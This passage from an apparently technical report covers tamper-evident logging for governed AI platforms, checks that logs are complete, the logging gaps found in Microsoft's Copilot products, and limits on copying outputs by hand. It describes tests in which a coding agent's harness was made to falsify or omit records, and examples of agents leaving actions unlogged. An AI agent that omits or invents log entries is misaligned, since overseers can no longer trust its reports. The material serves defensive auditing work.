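- root = H(ab || cd)

To prove that entry 2 belongs to the log, the regulator supplies the entry and two hashes, a and cd. The court computes b from the entry, combines it with a to get ab, and combines ab with cd to get the root. It then compares this root with the one the auditor holds. If anyone had altered the entry, the roots would differ.

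Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph. The court sees one entry and 20 hashes that look like random characters.

Agent Flight Recorder combines the tree with a chain. It builds a tree for every 100 entries and then hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's result:

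R(t) = H(M(t) || R(t−1))

M(t) is the Merkle root of batch t, and R(t) is the value that the system anchors. If someone deletes an entire batch, the next anchored value no longer matches the log. Proving that a log entry belongs to a batch of 100 takes seven hashes, or 224 bytes.

### Signing keys that do not last

Another method protects old entries by destroying the keys that could forge them. The logging system starts with a secret key, k(1), and the auditor has a copy. For entry 1, the system computes a tag from the entry and k(1). It computes the next key, k(2) = H(k(1)), and destroys k(1). It tags entry 2 with k(2), replaces k(2) the same way, and so on.

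An intruder who breaks in at entry 5,000 finds k(5,000) and can forge everything from there on. He cannot produce a new tag for entry 4,999, because computing a hash backwards is infeasible. If he deletes a thousand earlier entries, he has no keys to forge replacements. The auditor can derive every key from k(1) and check the whole log. In a variant with digital signatures, the auditor gets only the public keys and so can check entries but not forge them.

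Such schemes can protect what a system recorded before a break-in, but nothing it writes afterwards can be trusted. Bindschaedler and colleagues credit this principle to a 1999 paper by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. The schemes work better against intruders than against long-serving staff. An administrator who has had full rights since the first day can copy each key before the system destroys it. Even one who didn't plan ahead may find old keys in routine backups of the whole machine. An operator who relies on this method should keep the keys out of backups and, if possible, generate them in a hardware device that never releases them.

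### Choosing where to keep the log

The simplest improvement is to send each entry immediately to a separate log server whose administrators work for another department. The platform's own administrators have no account there, so they can tamper with an entry only before it is sent. The log server's administrators can rewrite any entry, but they have less reason to, and under separation of duties they have no access to the platform's other controls. This setup mostly requires time from someone outside the platform team who knows how to run a server.

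Write-once storage refuses changes and deletions until a set date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes for Amazon's S3 storage service:

- In governance mode, users with a special permission can delete a locked file or change its lock. Amazon's web console applies the override by default, so such a user can delete a log file without taking any extra step.
- In compliance mode, nobody can delete the file or shorten its lock, not even the root user, who otherwise has every right in the account. The only way to remove the file early is to delete the whole Amazon account.

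A supplier can truthfully describe either governance mode or compliance mode as write-once, so the buyer should ask which one the logs use and who can delete the account. AWS suggests testing retention periods in governance mode before switching to compliance mode, which is sensible as long as the switch is made.

Compliance mode still leaves gaps. The lock protects one version of a file, but anyone with ordinary write access can upload a newer version under the same name or add a marker that hides the old one. The original survives, but an investigator who opens only the latest version could read a forgery. A program can also set a lock period for each file it uploads, which overrides the default, so a misconfigured logging program could lock files for a day instead of seven years. The account's owner can prevent this by setting a minimum period. The lock also starts only when the file is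 uploaded. If the platform uploads its log once an hour, up to 12,000 entries are unprotected at any time.

On an air-gapped platform, the operator would need a similar device in the building. Anyone with a key to the room that holds it can remove the disks, but the loss would at least be obvious.

The second party that holds an anchor could be an auditor, a partner hospital or a timestamping authority (a service that signs a hash together with the date). Another option is a transparency log, a public list of hashes that its operator can only add to. The second party receives hashes and never sees the log itself. However, the entry counts show how busy the platform is, which a defence ministry may not want to reveal.

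A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so disputing organisations need not agree on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that 1,000 anchors would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. With one anchor every ten minutes, the regulator would pay about $362,000 a year on Ethereum or $121 on the cheaper network. These estimates assume that Ethereum's currency is priced at $2,500, and they depend on fees that can change quickly.

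| Choice | Who can still rewrite old entries unnoticed | Main cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate log server | The log server's administrators | Needs capable staff outside the platform team |
| Write-once storage, governance mode | Anyone with the override permission | Easily mistaken for compliance mode |
| Write-once storage, compliance mode | Nobody until the lock expires, if investigators read the original version | Mistakes and personal data stay as well |
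| Second-party anchor | Administrators who have the second party's help | Someone must compare the hashes |
| Blockchain anchor | Nobody, if someone makes the comparison | Fees, extra software and an outbound connection |

Bindschaedler and colleagues built the blockchain version but recommend it only where the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary in advance. They consider a hash chain and write-once storage enough for internal audits. Two organisations that can agree on an auditor may find a timestamping authority or transparency log cheaper and simpler.

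For the regulator, compliance mode plus an anchor with the outside auditor seems a good combination, since the locked copy preserves the original entries and the anchor would expose a forged version. The storage administrator can then delete expired entries but not recent ones, so he and the security officer can no longer erase the record of her visit to the pump project. For the two-person clinic, automatically sending the latest hash to a partner hospital every ten minutes could be enough. In both places, tampering could still go unnoticed unless someone outside the platform team regularly compares the hashes with the log, perhaps once a week, using a program that the administrators did not supply.

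### What the checks cost in Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues have measured the overhead of running this kind of log. Each entry in their system has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the material the model had consulted, the software versions, and any agent that had delegated the task. The system does not record the model's reasoning, partly because some providers may forbid it by contract. Dividing entries into fields makes them easier to search. In one test, a plain text search for a policy decision returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned just the correct match.

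In the measurements, each entry took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Plain logging already took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The abstract wrongly describes the totals as what the system "adds". Preparing and signing an anchor at the end of each batch of 100 took up to about 30 milliseconds. An analyst waiting several seconds for a model's answer would not notice these delays. At 200 events a minute, the log would grow by 147 megabytes a day, or about 377 gigabytes over seven years. Long prompts would make it larger, but storage is unlikely to be the obstacle.

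To test detection, the team edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because each entry in this design stores only its predecessor's hash, so no later entry could reveal them. (The chain in the regulator's example also stores each entry's own hash and would have caught a careless edit there.) With the Merkle trees added, the system detected these changes too. When the team instead produced a complete alternative history with valid hashes throughout, only the anchors detected it, in all ten attempts.

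These rates follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The events came from a generator, apart from 38 actions by a real coding agent. The team did not compare the program with signed hashes or a timestamping service. A platform with many simultaneous users might also slow down more than these figures suggest, because a single process has to put all entries in order.

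### Deleting personal data from a permanent log

A log that nobody can alter also keeps data that should be deleted. For example, an analyst's logged prompt might contain the name of a patient who has a right to have it erased under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If the regulator deletes the entry, the chain breaks, and a later investigator cannot easily tell the lawful deletion from a cover-up.

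Kodathala's solution keeps the sensitive text out of the chain. The gateway encrypts the text and stores it beside the entry, and the chain covers only the decision and a hash of the text. When the retention period ends, a program clears the encrypted text, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry recording the redaction. The chain still passes the check, and the log still shows that someone made a request and what the gateway decided. Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", though the term usually means destroying the encryption key rather than the encrypted text.

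On write-once storage, nobody can delete logged text before the lock expires. An operator who needs to erase it sooner has to destroy its encryption key, which leaves the text in place but unreadable. The key must be stored somewhere that permits deletion, and the operator must also delete every backup copy.

Agent Flight Recorder uses keys for erasure, but the way it derives them makes a single entry hard to erase. It computes each entry's key from a batch key, and each batch key from a master secret. Destroying one entry's key does not erase the entry, because anyone with the batch key can recompute the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore tell operators to destroy or replace the batch key. But under their formula, anyone who still has the master secret can recreate the batch key, so the operator would also have to replace the master secret and re-encrypt everything it wants to keep.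 An operator who expects many erasure requests would do better to give each patient's text its own random key.

Even after the text is destroyed, its hash remains in the log. If the text was as short as a patient number, someone could hash every possible number and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing it, and destroying that value together with the text, prevents this. The time, the project and the analyst's name may also point to a patient. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily someone could link the remaining details to a person.

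The operator can avoid much of the problem by logging a document's number instead of its contents. If the analyst later comes under suspicion, however, the investigator will know which files she used but not what she asked the model to do with them. Encrypting the prompts and keeping them for less time than the rest of the log seems a reasonable compromise. Erasure should require a second person's approval, because an administrator could otherwise use it to hide the content of an embarrassing request.

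### Legal duties

In AU-9, "Protection of Audit Information", part of its catalogue of security controls, NIST tells organisations to protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert named staff when they detect any of these. Stricter versions add write-once media, storage on a separate system, cryptographic protection and two-person approval. The basic control covers only unauthorised changes, so if an organisation has authorised its storage administrator to edit the log, those edits arguably comply.

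*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for, so holding secret files does not by itself make a platform high-risk. For most high-risk systems, the Act names purposes the records must serve, such as recognising risks and monitoring operation. It lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

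Two further articles set minimum periods for keeping logs. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

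None of these duties applies yet. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), an amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include the logging duties, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Older compliance guides may still give the earlier dates.

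The European Union's amendment appears to leave the wording of the logging articles unchanged, but it lets the European Commission limit certain requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate to an equivalent standard. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify which products and requirements the limits will apply to, so a maker of medical devices cannot yet be sure which logging rules it will face.

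Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not require cryptographic tamper evidence, so an ordinary table that an administrator can edit might satisfy it. The six-month minimum retention period is also short for an investigation. If the regulator discovered in March that someone had misused the pump reports the previous August, it could already have deleted the log while complying with the minimum.

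## Checking that the log records every action

When the engineer at the medicines regulator sent a test document straight to the model server, the log did not record it. Every hash in the log is still valid, and the latest one still matches the outside auditor's copy. Hash chains and anchors do not ensure log completeness, which means that the log contains every action it should. An investigator who runs both checks and sees them pass could easily conclude, wrongly, that nobody else used the model that day.

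### Why a log cannot prove its own completeness

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses the example of a firm whose AI agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each email first, and the agent writes its own log. In simplified form, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent's log for March lists two emails, and a person approved both.
2. Two histories fit this log. In one, the agent sent only those two emails. In the other, it also sent a third, which nobody approved and the agent did not log.
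3. An auditor who reads only this log must give the same verdict in both cases. "The firm kept to its policy" would be wrong in the second history, and "the firm broke its policy" would be wrong in the first. The auditor can only answer "undecidable".
4. Signatures, hash chains and anchors do not change this, because the third email never became an entry. The log passes every check in both histories.

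The auditor needs a record that the agent does not write and that would differ if the log had left out an action, such as the mail gateway's list of deliveries. In one of Zhao's cases, the agent's signed log passes its check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway lists four. This does not prove that the agent sent the fourth. The log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao reaches no verdict on that email until another record identifies the sender.

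Refuting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. If the approval log is known to be complete, one email the agent sent without a logged approval refutes the claim that "a person approves every email". To support the claim, the firm needs records that would have revealed any unapproved email. Zhao therefore recommends that operators name a "second writer" for every kind of important action and routinely check each of the two records against the other. The proof assumes that the second writer is accurate and that the agent may omit actions but never invents them. Zhao made up the emails for teaching and has not tested the method on real records.

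### The experiment with 28 false records

Zhao cites *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a hash chain on records with invented text as well as omissions. The experiment used aider, a program that lets a language model edit code. Aider passes messages between the model and the computer, and it also writes the record of what happened. The team added a hash chain to this record, then made aider falsify the record as it worked. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

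A process outside aider's control kept a second log of all traffic with the model, every program that started and every file that changed. The team compared this log with aider's own record, counting anything missing from aider's record as an omission and anything found only there as an invention. The comparison revealed all 28 falsehoods.

These perfect scores are unsurprising, since a hash chain covers whatever text it receives and the team knew in advance what was false. In a later, harder test, the team fixed the comparison rules before the records existed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

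The team also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding program, accepts one action per reply. When a model's reply contained several, SWE-agent rejected it and prompted the model for a single action, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, 19 of 28 records in one set were missing some of the model's requests, though all 19 looked complete.

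Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for keeping a second one. Three human readers examined each of 115 altered records, and by majority they correctly flagged 37% as altered and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. One language model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but only by flagging 42% of the originals too.

An outside log can also be wrong if it covers only the messages. In 14 further runs, the team changed any failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the message log, so the log contained the false results too. The outside log of programs still showed the failures, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where tests had failed. A governed AI platform should therefore have outside records of both what reaches the model and which documents users open.

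### Two failures in Microsoft's Copilot

Microsoft says that log entries for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, refer to the files Copilot used for an answer. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of a software company, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording this. He found the fault by chance while testing a product that relies on the log. He then learned to cause it at will, so a user could have done the same to hide their activity. His own account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, describes the log as empty, while heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry. In both accounts, the log did not show which file the user had seen.

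Korman reported the fault to Microsoft immediately. By July 10 Copilot's behaviour had changed, and on August 2 Microsoft told him that the full fix would come on August 17. Microsoft declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, because customers would receive the fix automatically. When Korman objected, Microsoft added that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". On August 14 it told him it had no plans to inform customers. Korman argued that it should, because some of them, such as organisations handling medical data, rely on the log to meet legal duties.

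Korman's argument is stronger, because repairing the fault does not restore the missing entries. Anyone investigating the affected period has to work with an incomplete log, as UK Biobank's investigators did. That period may be long. heise online reports that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had described the logging errors at a security conference in August 2024. Neither account gives the number of missing entries. Korman bases his claim that customers' logs are "probably wrong" on how easily he came across the fault.

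Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, failed to log some administrative actions, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026). Researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, created an agent, carried out actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, waited 24 hours and searched the log. Four kinds of action were missing: changing an agent's login settings, changing the settings of its conversation log, sharing it and publishing it. An editor could have opened an agent to anonymous users and switched off its conversation log without leaving a record of either change.

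Datadog identified the gaps on August 29, 2025, and reported them on September 2. Microsoft repaired all four by October 5, and Datadog's retest confirmed this. In November, changes to login and conversation-log settings were again missing from the log. Microsoft planned another repair for January, after which the log recorded one of the two types of change some of the time. On March 2, 2026, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the fault. When Datadog published its report on March 10, both kinds of entry were still unreliable. An operator who stopped testing the log after October would have missed the later failures.

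### How entries go missing

In both Copilot cases, and in SWE-agent, the application that did the work also produced the log entries. Microsoft says all Copilot Studio logging happens "at the SDK layer", meaning in the programming components the application uses. A fault there can let an action succeed without being logged.

Some actions take a path that the log does not cover, such as the engineer's direct login. Copilot Studio's log omits some channels and can record events only for users with a Microsoft 365 licence. A batch tool runs many actions from one script, so most of an agent's work can appear in the log as only a few entries. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) reports a test in which an agent ran 86% of its 1,283 actions through such a tool, and the gateway logged each script as a single call.

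A log entry can also lack the detail needed to be of much use. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but neither the query nor the data it returned. An investigator learns that something happened but cannot reconstruct it. Copilot Studio's audit log similarly holds a reference to each conversation, while the text is stored elsewhere. Microsoft lets customers set the retention period for that text to zero days, in which case the reference points to text that has not been kept.

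Logs that infer actions from their effects are less reliable when actions happen simultaneously. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that compares a folder before and after each command. If two commands finish before the first comparison runs, the software cannot determine which one changed a file, so it marks the link between command and file as "inferred". It can also miss a very fast command's changes entirely.

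An update can drop an event type from the log, as may have happened in Copilot Studio between October and November. It can also rename one. Datadog and Microsoft give slightly different names for the event that records changes to the conversation-log settings, so an alert that searches for one exact name would miss events logged under the other.

Finally, a crash can erase log entries that the system has confirmed but not yet written to disk. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a program that decides whether an AI agent may act and logs each decision in a hash chain. With the database set to confirm entries before saving them, five crashes erased the records of seven decisions that the agent's software had already received. The shortened chain still passed its check every time.

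### Countermeasures

One way to make sure the log records every action is to send every request through a single gateway. The model server should accept requests only from the gateway, and the network should enforce this. Maintenance logins bypass the gateway, so they need a separate record. The gateway should save each log entry before it forwards the request, and refuse the request if it cannot save the entry.

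Shaw measured how well this order of steps works. In 70 runs, most of them with a deliberate fault such as a database crash or a full disk, clients sent 155,946 requests. All 125,112 decisions that reached the clients were in the log exactly once. However, users cannot work while the log is down, and the system refused 29,166 requests, nearly a fifth. Saving each entry also took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. One customer's log could still handle about 58 decisions a second on a laptop, compared with the regulator's 200 events a minute, or just over three a second. Shaw did not test a power failure.

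The second is to record actions outside the component being watched, under an account that the component cannot use. Brueckner and colleagues, who work for the company that makes K-Dense BYOK, say its agent has no tool for writing to the log. The agent could presumably still edit the log with a command, because the log is a plain text file in the project folder and the agent can run commands with the user's permissions. At the regulator, the gateway and the model server each send a record to the log store, where the platform engineer cannot alter either record.

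Scheduled test actions show whether the log has stopped recording a type of event. An operator can easily adapt Datadog's method by having a test account log in every morning, summarise a harmless file, request a forbidden workflow and change a permission on a dummy project. The next day, a program checks that each action appears in the log with the right user, file and time. The operator should repeat the test after every update and, once a month, include rarer actions such as opening the emergency account.

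A daily test soon finds a fault that loses half the log entries for one type of event, because the test has only about a 3% chance of passing five days in a row. If the fault loses one entry in 300, the test would take about ten months on average to find it. Tests also cover only the situations that somebody thought of. The Microsoft 365 Copilot fault affected only some requests, so a test that sent the same request every day could have missed it. Varying the requests helps a little, but rare losses are easier to find by comparing independent counts.

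### Tracing 37 missing entries

If the regulator's model server reports 10,037 requests for one day and the log contains 10,000, someone first has to confirm that both numbers count the same thing over the same period. Microsoft warns that a single action in Copilot Studio can trigger several log events, and a request sent just before midnight may appear under different dates in the two records.

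The records officer then compares the requests in the log with those on the model server, one by one. The gateway gives every request a unique number and passes that number to the server, so a program can match the two lists even if the clocks differ. In this invented case, every log entry matches a server request, but another 37 server requests have no matching log entry.

| Requests left over | What the server's record shows | Probable cause | What to do |
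|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | No gateway number, identical short text, one every 100 minutes or so | A monitoring program checks that the model still answers | Confirm the source, then count these requests separately |
| 9 | The same number as a logged request, a few seconds later | The gateway tried again after a slow reply | Count each number once |
| 8 | Valid numbers, all within 40 seconds | The log store restarted and lost entries | Make the gateway save entries before forwarding requests |
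| 5 | Valid numbers, all from a translation workflow | That morning's update dropped an event type | Suspend the workflow and repair it |
| 1 | No gateway number, sent from the model server itself at 18:40 | An administrator used the model directly | Compare with the login record and ask the administrator |

The first two rows account for 23 requests, and no record of anyone's work was lost there. The next two account for 13 requests that users really made. The regulator should add a dated note to the log listing these 13, without inserting entries that look original. The gateway may still have details of who made the requests.

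The last request matters most, even though it is only one in ten thousand. The login record shows that the platform engineer was on the server at 18:40, and he says he was testing a repair. The size of the request would help check his account, because a test sentence has perhaps twenty words, while sixty hospital reports could have fifty thousand. If the server's record does not include the size, the regulator has only the engineer's explanation.

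Most of this work is needed only once. After the first week, the program can set aside the monitoring requests and repeated attempts automatically, so staff see only the unexplained differences. Staff should not set a tolerance such as "ignore differences below 0.5%", because that would have hidden all 37. The partner hospital that already holds the two-person clinic's hashes could run the same comparison for the clinic once a week.

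### What matching counts still fail to prove

If the log loses 12 entries and records 12 others twice, the two totals will still be equal, so comparing them won't reveal either error. This is another reason to match individual requests.

Even when the two counts match exactly, they include only actions that reached both counters. An administrator who opens the document database directly, or copies the model's weights to another machine and runs the model there, changes neither count. Theodoro simulated a log in which the gateway numbered every request, so that gaps in the numbers revealed lost entries. When 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, the range estimated from those gaps contained the true total in only 0.2% of trials.

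If the records share no numbering, an operator can use their overlap to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. Suppose one log has 900 actions, another has 800, and 720 appear in both. The first log recorded 90% of the actions in the second, so it probably recorded about 90% of all actions, which suggests a total of 1,000. Together the logs contain 980, so about 20 are missing from both. This works only if the logs lose entries independently. In Theodoro's live test, an outage hit two activity logs at once, and the range estimated from them contained the true total in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of what the actions had changed raised this to 269. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs, mostly for timing faults. The method can also fail without any sign in its output, so a platform with a gateway should rely on request numbers.

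A matching entry may still be wrong or incomplete. An entry with no file name, like those heise online describes, still counts as one entry, and so does one that names the wrong user because two people share an account. An entry also doesn't prove that the action took place. In Shaw's tests, the log contained 287 decisions that never reached the software that requested them. An analyst accused because of such an entry might never have seen the file, so the regulator should also record whether the model's answer reached her screen.

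## Reducing the copying of outputs by hand

The regulator's log can record that the summary of the pump reports reached the analyst's screen, but not what she did with it next. The output check doesn't help either unless she exports a file.

### Routes that need no file

The analyst can copy the summary from the platform and paste it into her ordinary email if both are open on the same computer. A screenshot takes about as long, and common phone and office software can turn the picture back into text. She can print the summary and put it in her bag, or photograph the screen with her phone. She can also retype it on another machine, read it out over the telephone, or remember it.

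Software can also copy outputs. If a user opens the platform in a web browser, an AI add-on may read the page and send the text to the add-on's maker. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that at the average company more than 15% of users had unauthorised AI add-ons. An operator can prevent this by accepting connections only from browsers whose add-ons it controls.

| Route | Trace the operator may have | Main way to limit it |
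|---|---|---|
| Clipboard | The copy and the paste, sometimes with the text | A clipboard that does not reach outside the platform |
| Screenshot | The capture, if the operator manages the computer | Software that blanks the window in captures |
| Printing | User, time and number of pages | No printer, or a supervised one |
| Photograph | None on the platform | A room without phones |
| Retyping elsewhere | None on the platform | Less detail on the screen |
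| Memory | None | Less detail on the screen |

When someone photographs, retypes or memorizes a summary, this is usually discovered only when the information turns up somewhere it should not be. Investigators can then use the log to list everyone who saw the summary. The list is useful if it is short, say three people, but hardly helps if it has three hundred names.

### Why a model's answer is easier to carry

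Before the regulator had a model, the length of the sixty reports gave them some protection against copying by hand. They contain about 50,000 words, and someone typing 40 words a minute would need almost 21 hours to copy them. The model can reduce them to a 120-word paragraph, which the same person could type in three minutes. The paragraph need not be longer even if the source material runs to thousands of pages.

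The *Enterprise GenAI Security Report 2025*, from the security company LayerX, treats staff typing data into chatbots as a smaller risk than pasting it, because "there is usually a limit to how much" a person will type. This reasoning is sound for raw documents but not for a model's answers, because the model has already selected the part worth typing.

The answer can also be more sensitive than any of its source documents. For example, a summary of reports from several hospitals might show that all the faulty pumps came from one factory, which no single hospital had noticed. Because that finding exists only in the summary, it is not on any list of protected documents, and its wording matches none of them.

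### What LayerX's 77% measures

Most of the published evidence is about people copying text from ordinary office computers into public chatbots, rather than out of governed AI platforms. It is still relevant to governed platforms because it shows how readily people move text by hand into a useful tool. A public chatbot is also a likely place for someone to take a platform's summary if they want to polish it.

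LayerX's *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report 2025* (2025) states that "77% of employees paste data into GenAI tools", which is the figure journalists quote most. The same report says that 45% of employees use AI at all, so 77% cannot be a share of all employees. It is most likely a share of AI users, as TechRadar's *Watch out* reads it, though LayerX never defines the group.

SC Media applied the 77% figure to all employees. *Widespread Corporate Data Leaks via ChatGPT Use by Employees* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, went further, stating that 77% of employees pasted *sensitive* data. LayerX's own figure for personal or payment card data is 22%. Underhill's (2025) headline, *77% of Employees Leak Data via ChatGPT, Report Finds*, also refers to employees, but the article's text gives 77% as ChatGPT's share of chatbot access.

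LayerX published the 77% figure twice in the same year, for two unrelated things. That last meaning comes from the earlier report, in which 77% was ChatGPT's share and only 18% of employees pasted anything into an AI tool.

If AI users are the right base for the later figure, about 35% of employees pasted something into an AI tool. Between 8% and 10% of employees pasted personal or card data, depending on whether the 22% refers to people who paste or to all AI users. Both shares are still large, but well below 77%.

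LayerX collects the data through an extension in its customers' browsers. The customers are all large organisations, but the report does not give the number of companies or users, or the period the data covers. It also does not explain how the software classifies a paste as sensitive, so an email signature with a name and telephone number might count. Some of the figures are inconsistent. For people using personal accounts, one page gives 14 pastes a day, at least three of them sensitive, and another gives 15, four of them sensitive. None of this makes the finding false, but LayerX has a commercial interest in it because it sells products that monitor and block this kind of pasting.

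### Figures from 2026

Akamai's newer *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) is not a fully independent source, because it uses data from LayerX, which Akamai has bought. It found that 18% of employees used AI weekly, 48% used it at all, and 47% of employees' AI conversations ran through personal accounts.

Verizon reports that 45% of employees regularly use AI on work devices and that 67% of users do so through non-corporate accounts. Verizon probably repeated LayerX's measurements rather than confirming them independently. It lists LayerX as a contributor, and both figures also appear in LayerX's October 2025 report. Verizon's figures for the previous year, 15% and 72%, match LayerX's earlier report.

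The apparent tripling from 15% to 45% is also somewhat doubtful. LayerX counted weekly users to get 15%, whereas Verizon now counts anyone who opens an AI tool at least once every 15 days. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says that use of unapproved AI tripled to 45%, but the report's figure also includes approved use.

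KQ2's *Nearly 2 in 5 US workers have put company information into personal AI accounts* reports a July 2026 survey of 500 American workers, commissioned by a law firm. In it, 38% admitted entering work information into an AI account their employer does not control, and 23% said they had pasted internal emails, memos or documents. The firm handles business disputes, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it published its method and margin of error (about 4.4 percentage points). ASIS International describes a larger poll of 6,500 people in seven countries, in which 43% said they shared sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge.

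Official bodies have published less. The Dutch data protection authority has received more reports of data breaches caused by staff using chatbots at work, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*. In one Dutch case, employees of the municipality of Eindhoven put personal data into public AI tools. Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, attributes this to ignorance and convenience, not malice. The authority's warning shows that regulators are hearing about the problem, but reports can also rise because organisations have become better at noticing breaches.

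Some research suggests more caution among users. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) cites a 2023 interview study in which employees, most of whom had no company policy to follow, had worked out their own ways of keeping sensitive information out of chatbots. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), on critical infrastructure, finds that the literature offers little insight into how highly regulated sectors manage unapproved AI. Perhaps a third of office workers paste work text into chatbots, but nobody has published a rate for people copying answers out of a governed AI platform.

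### Clipboards, rooms and shorter answers

A remote desktop runs the analyst's session on the platform's machines and sends only a picture of it to her own computer. The operator can switch off the shared clipboard, or make it one-way so that she can paste a question into the platform but cannot paste the answer into an email. This is easy to do and blocks the easiest way to copy outputs. An administrator can reverse the setting just as easily, so changing it should be one of the actions that need a second person's approval.

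Blocking the clipboard doesn't stop other software on the user's computer from possibly capturing the screen image, or stop the user from photographing it with a phone. It also causes mistakes, because people have to retype what they can't paste. Someone who gets one character in 300 wrong will mistype a twelve-character serial number about 4% of the time, and recalling the wrong pump is worse for a regulator than letting someone paste the number. The operator could build a workflow that releases only serial numbers.

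On an air-gapped platform, the two machines share no clipboard. Staff can still photograph outputs, take them out on paper, retype them or memorise them, and they have more reason to do so because every other route is slow.

Phone-free rooms, with lockers at the door, prevent most photographs, but people can still take notes. The ban also has to cover smart watches and camera glasses. Giving up a phone is harder for some people than for others. A doctor on call needs to be reachable, a parent may want the school to be able to call, and some people with diabetes read their glucose sensor on a phone. The regulator could use such a room for a few especially sensitive projects, but a hospital ward or someone working from home could not.

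The operator can also limit what the model displays. The summary might give the number of injuries and the pump model but leave out patients' names unless the analyst asks for them and gives a reason. Shortening the answer is a weaker measure, because a user can get the missing details by asking follow-up questions. It may even backfire, since a short answer is easier to remember and retype. Leaving out names and addresses by default protects the patients even if someone copies out the rest of the summary, but it does not protect other secrets, such as the name of the factory.

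### Why matching text misses a paraphrase

Data loss prevention (DLP) software scans files, messages and pasted text for sensitive content, then issues a warning or blocks the transfer. According to Akamai, it usually relies on exact matching, fingerprints, search patterns, dictionaries and predefined classifications. These methods work well on copied documents, card numbers and official markings. When CISA's acting director uploaded marked documents to ChatGPT, automated sensors detected the uploads.

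The simplest form of exact matching compares hashes, so changing one comma in a protected file is enough to defeat it. A fingerprint is more tolerant because it stores many short pieces of the text. Suppose the software records every run of five consecutive words, and one hospital report contains this invented sentence:

"The pump delivered twelve millilitres instead of two, and the patient, Maria Lind, stopped breathing."

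It has 15 words and so 11 runs of five. If the analyst deletes the name and pastes the rest, the new sentence has nine runs, of which seven match the original. The software would probably flag it. The model's summary, however, reads:

"One woman went into respiratory arrest after receiving six times the prescribed dose."

This sentence also has nine runs, and none of them matches. It contains no name that a dictionary would match and no number in a recognisable format. The wording changed because models reword text when they summarise it, not because the analyst tried to disguise anything.

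Software that compares meaning, for example using embeddings, could connect the two sentences. But it might also flag a training slide about infusion pumps, a newspaper article on the same fault, or a nurse's question about a normal dose. If the operator makes it less sensitive to avoid these false alarms, it misses more paraphrases. Akamai adds that information can leave in fragments, spread over many prompts that each look harmless, so software that checks one paste at a time may miss the leak.

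### How many alerts are real

Suppose staff make 100,000 pastes a day, of which 1% are sensitive. The DLP software detects 90% of the sensitive pastes and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

- Of the 1,000 sensitive pastes, it flags 900 and misses 100.
- Of the 99,000 harmless pastes, it flags 1,980.
- Staff therefore receive 2,880 alerts, of which 900, or about 31%, are real.

If each alert takes three minutes to check, the day's alerts take 144 hours, which is full-time work for 18 people. The general formula for the share of real alerts is

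share = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the proportion of pastes that are sensitive, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumptions | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
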